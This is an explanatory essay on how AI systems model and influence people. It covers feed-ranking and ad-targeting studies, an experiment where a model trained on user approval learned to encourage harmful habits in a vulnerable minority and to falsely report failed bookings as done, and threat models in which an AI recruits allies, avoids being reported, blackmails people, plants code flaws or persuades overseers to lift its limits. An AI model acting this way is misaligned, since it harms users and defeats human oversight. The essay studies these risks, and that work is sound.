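Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on shifted people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot, although the two studies used different questions. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

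The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. This would help explain why switching it off changed so little, and perhaps why the Meta experiment found no effect. These follows also show how a ranker could have a lasting effect without planning ahead. X's current system makes 15 predictions, one of which is the chance that a user will follow a post's author, and every new follow changes what that user sees later.

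The estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed comes from about 1,200 people who were using the chronological feed even though it wasn't the default, and they may differ from typical users. X's algorithm and users have also changed since 2023, so the effect may be different now.

More importantly for Russell's argument, the study didn't measure whether people became more predictable. Their views could have changed simply because they saw more conservative posts. A platform could test the argument directly by randomly assigning some users to a ranker that optimises for the next click and others to one that optimises for engagement over several months. It would then show both groups the same varied selection of posts and check whether the second group's choices had become narrower and easier to predict.

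### Changing how people feel

A feed can change people's feelings within days. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for a week before the 2024 election. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. One experiment moved these posts down, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and the other added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

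People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. While using the feed, the first group was about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale and the second about 5 points angrier, but the effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes had no significant effect on how often people visited the site or how much they liked and reshared posts.

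The extension used the same rule for everybody to move hostile posts down, so it needed no knowledge of the individual. X had already personalised the feeds, but the change that improved people's feelings relied only on a judgement about the posts.

A longer trial found a small effect of the same kind. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported more negative experiences on social media. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers,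 so people who mostly used a phone would have seen much less of the new ranking.

### Advertising to a personality

Advertisers can also use a person model to choose the message. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, ran Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by likes that earlier research had linked to a trait. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they wrote one set of advertisements for extraverts and another for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. People were about 50% more likely to buy when the advertisement matched their presumed personality.

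The advertisements still had very little effect on most people. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to roughly 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. Like most of the advertising studies described earlier, the study compared well-matched advertisements with badly matched ones rather than with the best single advertisement.

The economists Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more serious objection in 2018. The researchers had chosen the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which people in each audience saw which advertisement, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. Suppose an audience of 1,000 extraverts includes 100 keen shoppers, who buy 5% of the time, while the others buy 0.1% of the time. Two advertisements work equally well, and each reaches 500 people. If the software shows the first to 80 of the keen shoppers and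 the second to the other 20, the first will produce about 4.4 purchases on average and the second about 1.5. The first advertisement would look about three times as persuasive only because more keen shoppers saw it.

Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Their argument has some merit, because matched advertisements did better with both audiences, which wouldn't happen if the software simply favoured one advertisement. But the software could have learned separately which people in each audience responded to which advertisement, and only delivering the advertisements at random would settle the question.

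The best-known attempt to use such methods in politics was by Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly through a personality quiz taken by their friends. The ICO investigated and reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mainly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted its claims. The company's models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for new people, a weakness that transfer tests have also shown in models of mood. The ICO found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum, but it was investigating how the company used data and didn't measure whether the advertisements changed any votes.

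Advertisers today may have little need for personality profiles. They can supply several advertisements and let the platform's model find the people most likely to respond to each, without anyone identifying the trait that makes them respond.

### Learning whom to flatter

Language models can acquire a similar ability if developers train them on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its replies, trained it on those ratings, then repeated the process.

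In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Each user's background contained clues, such as signs of gullibility or independent thinking. The effect didn't depend on these particular clues, because the model also learned to target the minority when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

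Profiling its users earned the model the most approval, though nobody had told it to profile them. Suppose 98% of users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of sound advice 30% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval 79% of the time. Using personal information to encourage only the minority raises that to 80.2%. Even for a gain of just 1.2 percentage points, a model will tend to learn to do this in training if the conversation reveals which group a user is in.

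In this way, training for approval can itself produce a person model, though a crude one that sorts people into only two groups. Developers normally train models on the judgements of paid raters, and Williams and colleagues point out that the models usually have no information about those raters. Such a model can learn only what pleases raters on average, which makes it a response model. Users reveal much more about themselves, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to treat different users differently.

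Standard tests would probably fail to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but had side effects. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped making this false claim but learned to talk users out of booking.

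The experiment used small models and conversations of one or two turns, and other language models simulated the users. Susceptible real people may be harder to identify, or may reward harmful advice less reliably.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The episode confirms that training on real users' approval can contribute to harmful behaviour in a deployed system, but flattering everybody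 requires only a response model. A company could test whether a model had also learned to single out susceptible people by sending it the same request with different users' histories and comparing the replies.

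## Arguments about more capable AI: is a model of people the dangerous part?

The chatbot that learned which users to encourage in bad habits was a small language model, and nobody had intended it to learn that. Some researchers worry that a far more capable system would manipulate people deliberately. One proposed safeguard is to stop such a system from learning about people.

### The case for AI without human models

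Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged AI safety researchers to work more on systems without "human models". The term covers any learned model of what people want, approve of, think or do, so even a response model would count. Most practical proposals for making advanced AI safe relied on human models, because the AI was supposed to learn its goals from people's statements, choices or ratings.

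Their first concern was that giving an AI a model of people makes its work harder to check. In their example, an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and people review the design before construction. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good, but if it also knows what reviewers look for, it may have found a design that merely looks good.

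An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve all of those. If they also approve a tenth of the bad ones, 91% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned to make bad designs that pass 80% of the time, that share falls to 56%.

Their second concern was bugs. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they wrote, meaning that a small mistake in building the first kind of system could produce the second. A system that had to hide its activity from its overseers could do so much more easily if it could predict what they would overlook. Accidentally reversing the sign of an AI's goal would also be less dangerous if the goal concerned abstract puzzles rather than human welfare. Even if an AI correctly cared about people's values, outsiders could threaten the things it cared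 about.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a concrete version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else.

Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that avoiding human models would be difficult. A machine that proves theorems doesn't by itself improve anyone's life, and turning a vague wish into a precise task is hard without some knowledge of people. A transit system is for people to use, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. For some jobs, imitating human thinking may work best.

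### Objections to the proposal

The claim about design space seems too broad. The clinic's model of missed appointments is a human model, but it only produces a probability for each patient. To manipulate anyone, it would also need a goal, a way to act and a way to learn what its actions cause, and a programmer is unlikely to add all of these by mistake. This objection is much weaker for a language model that already talks to people and carries out tasks for them.

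A later version of the argument counts two kinds of thinking as close if overseers can't tell them apart. With good enough tools, overseers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. It could be far harder to tell whether an AI is thinking about people in order to help them or to trick them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

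But such a ban would conflict with other kinds of oversight. When people rate how an AI reasons as well as whether its answer is right, the AI learns about those people from their ratings. Critics of the proposal think this kind of oversight could reduce risk more than keeping the AI ignorant of people would.

Even without a model of its reviewers, an AI may end up with flaws that developers can't see if they reject each flawed transit design and adjust the AI until the flaws stop appearing. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but expect the effect to be weaker than in an AI that models its reviewers.

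Critics also doubt that a very capable AI would stay ignorant of people. If it had goals in the outside world, it would have a reason to learn about the people who could help or stop it, and it might learn quickly. The proposal is therefore more convincing for a system somewhat better than people at physics than for one that surpasses them at everything.

Many useful systems also have to model people to serve them well. A medical assistant needs to recognise that a frightened patient may say he understands when he doesn't. A more practical policy might be to favour uses such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing, where most of the work is modelling people.

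### What language models changed

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that an AI trained on human text and video was much more likely to develop human models than one trained in computer-generated worlds. Developers have since trained their most capable general systems on vast amounts of human writing, and usually on people's ratings too. Avoiding human models would now mean developing a separate kind of AI, which would probably be less useful for most purposes. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, show that AI without human models can solve some scientific problems.

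Developers withhold some knowledge from general models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing documents about a dangerous subject from the training data kept a model with 6.9 billion parameters from becoming capable in that subject. Attempts to restore the ability with up to 305 million tokens (word fragments) of further training failed.

According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), leading developers increasingly filter data in this way, but labelling enough of it accurately is difficult. The paper discusses an alternative that confines the unwanted knowledge to chosen parts of the network, which developers can then remove. Either method will probably work better for a specialised subject than for human behaviour, because almost every novel, email and forum argument contains information about how people think.

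Other researchers would remove an AI's goals rather than its knowledge of people. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* proposes a system that estimates probabilities and explores hypotheses but has no goals of its own. Its training data would distinguish "Newton has an apple" from "Newton said 'I have an apple'", so it would learn that what people say may be untrue. Such a system would still need to model people, but it would have no goal to pursue by manipulating them.

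### Can sensor data already be used to steer people?

Some writers think existing technology is dangerous enough. *Sensor Exposure can Compromise the Human Brain in the 2020s*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that technology companies and intelligence agencies may already be able to change people's values without their noticing, or will be able to before 2030. In this account, algorithms would compare billions of hours of data on scrolling, eye movements and heart rates, then try combinations of posts until one worked. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

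| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Platforms record people's reactions on a huge scale | Strong for clicks, views and purchases. The post offers no direct evidence of mass recording through webcams or heart-rate sensors. |
| Small differences in reactions reveal what a person thinks | Weak. Models that infer a new person's mood from a phone or watch do little better than chance, but outsiders can't test the largest datasets. |
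| Trial and error finds posts that change people | Partial. It can increase clicks, viewing time and daily steps, and X's feed shifted some political opinions. |
| What worked on similar people will work on a chosen target | Mostly assumed. Many models transfer badly to new people. |
| The method can change someone's deepest values unnoticed | Assumed. Seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change which party people identified with. |

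The post's author admits not knowing what such algorithms would find, because only the organisations that hold the data could run them. The author also treats others' failed attempts as only weak evidence against the theory, arguing that latecomers usually fail. This makes the theory hard to disprove.

The post also acknowledges that the method works only on measurable outcomes, and a slow loss of faith in a cause is much harder to measure than scrolling. Some of the advice, such as covering webcams and spending less time on feeds, is easy enough to be worth following even if the theory is wrong.

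*Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) makes a more modest argument. Its "doll" is a model of one person and their intentions, which software builds from the person's digital traces, comparisons with other people and machine-learning predictions. The person can't correct the doll or permanently delete it, because its data come from many companies. If one company erases its copy, anyone with the underlying data can make another.

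Much of the harm that Slavkovik and colleagues describe is more ordinary than the name suggests, and doesn't require anyone to control a person by manipulating the model. A lender or landlord might look up a score and refuse an application, or people might change their behaviour because they fear a bad score. This can happen even if the model is inaccurate. An applicant could lose a flat because the debts of another man with the same name ended up in his file.

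Slavkovik and colleagues describe their analysis as conceptual and leave it to later work to find out how common such dolls are. Combining the data may also be harder than they imply, because formats and meanings often differ.

### How persuasive could an AI become?

In a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI will become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. In text conversations, AI has already been more persuasive than the experts researchers have tested it against.

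*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

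Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The study therefore gives little reason to think the AI won by understanding its listeners better.

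The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Sceptics doubt that more intelligence would turn this advantage into near-total control. An AI that communicates only by text receives limited information about a person and has few ways to act on them. The person can close the laptop, ask a friend or refuse. People often persuade each other by offering money, status or company, which an AI may not be able to provide. Famous leaders also depended on loyal organisations and favourable circumstances, so their success doesn't show what words alone can do.

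People who expect AI to become much more persuasive sometimes compare brains to image-recognition networks, which can be fooled by small, carefully chosen changes to a picture. But attackers usually find those changes by studying the network or testing it many times. Nobody has a comparable copy of a person's brain, and real people remember earlier attempts to influence them. An AI could practise on a simulated person, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did, but their simulation only had to reproduce simple choices in a laboratory game. Current digital twins are poor at predicting how one person's answers to unfamiliar questions will differ from another's.

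A lack of practice on real people may be what limits an AI's ability to influence them. Language models learn about people mainly by reading, which doesn't show how someone would have reacted to different words. Paying enough people to practise on would be expensive, and an AI that practised on other AIs might learn tricks that work only on AIs.

However, companies already have some of the necessary data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that businesses spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on digital advertising and can quickly learn what works. Chatbot companies also hold huge numbers of conversations, and in some of them users say they have changed their minds. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported Hackenburg and colleagues' study, doesn't allow most of the study's transcripts to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could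 be used to train persuasive models.

The reward model in the earlier British experiments learned from data of this kind and brought only moderate gains. Its training conversations included data only on immediate changes of opinion, not on which changes last.

### Persuading a few well-placed people

An AI might not need to be extraordinarily persuasive to become dangerous. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another online post, argues that an AI could support several ambitious people, then concentrate on those who made progress. The head of an AI company would be an especially valuable ally, because the company's models write software for many other organisations and talk to hundreds of millions of people.

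The author wrote the post in response to a friend who argued that societies resist attempts to take power, because people notice unusual events and adapt. The author replies that Lenin and Napoleon succeeded anyway. But people remember them because they succeeded, and many others with similar ambitions failed. The author also cites users who have developed delusions while talking to chatbots. These cases suggest that some people are vulnerable, but not that an AI could choose a person in advance and direct them towards a particular goal.

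How much an AI would need to know about people depends on whether it is used to influence a large group or a particular person. For a large group, the average response may be enough. If a message changes the votes of 2% of a million people, it changes 20,000 votes, and the sender doesn't need to know whose. A comment on *Is AI safety dropping the ball on privacy* points out that an AI could learn such general patterns from people who don't mind sharing their data. Someone who keeps her own data private is harder to target individually, but she is still exposed to messages that work on most people.

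Influencing one chosen person is harder, because a message that works on 2% of people will probably fail on that person. The sensor exposure argument therefore assumes a good model of the person, built partly from data about similar people. The plan to support several allies requires less modelling, provided that any one of the candidates would be suitable. If each of 100 candidates independently has a 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 87%.

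That calculation leaves out the risk of exposure. Suppose the AI approaches candidates one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting it. The AI is then about two and a half times as likely to be reported first as to find an ally first. A person model that identified who would agree and who would keep quiet could greatly improve the AI's chances, even if it didn't improve the AI's arguments.

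Coordinating many people towards one aim could require the most modelling. If an AI needs an engineer to grant access before a manager signs a contract, without either of them alerting a colleague, it has to predict how they will react to each other as well as to its messages. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at long sequences of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and this task resembles such a sequence. But coordination can be simpler if people want to cooperate. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that a likeable AI, even one that isn't especially clever, could bring together people who are already dissatisfied and let them do the planning.

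### Control without persuasion

An AI with money or authority could get people to act without changing their beliefs. To have 100 parcels delivered, it could raise the fee until enough couriers accepted. It would need a response model, in this case a rough estimate of how many people accept at each fee, but it would not need to know why any of them needs the work. The couriers might not know they were working for an AI.

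Threats can require just as little psychology. Someone who finds compromising photographs can blackmail their owner without a detailed model of the owner's mind, because most people would fear exposure. An AI would need access to the secret and a believable way to release it. It is harder to predict who would go to the police instead of complying, and a model of the person might help with that.

Control over services may require the least knowledge of people. A system that approves loans, assigns shifts or manages a building's locks can change what thousands of people do by changing a rule. If the system managing the locks stops opening a door at six o'clock, everyone has to leave another way, whatever they believe. An AI that writes widely used software could gain this kind of power by hiding a flaw in the code, which takes knowledge of computers rather than of people.

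Keeping an AI ignorant of human psychology would do little to prevent any of this. Limiting what it can spend, which accounts it can open and which systems it can change without human approval would address the problem more directly. But an AI that understood people well might still persuade whoever has authority over those limits to lift them.
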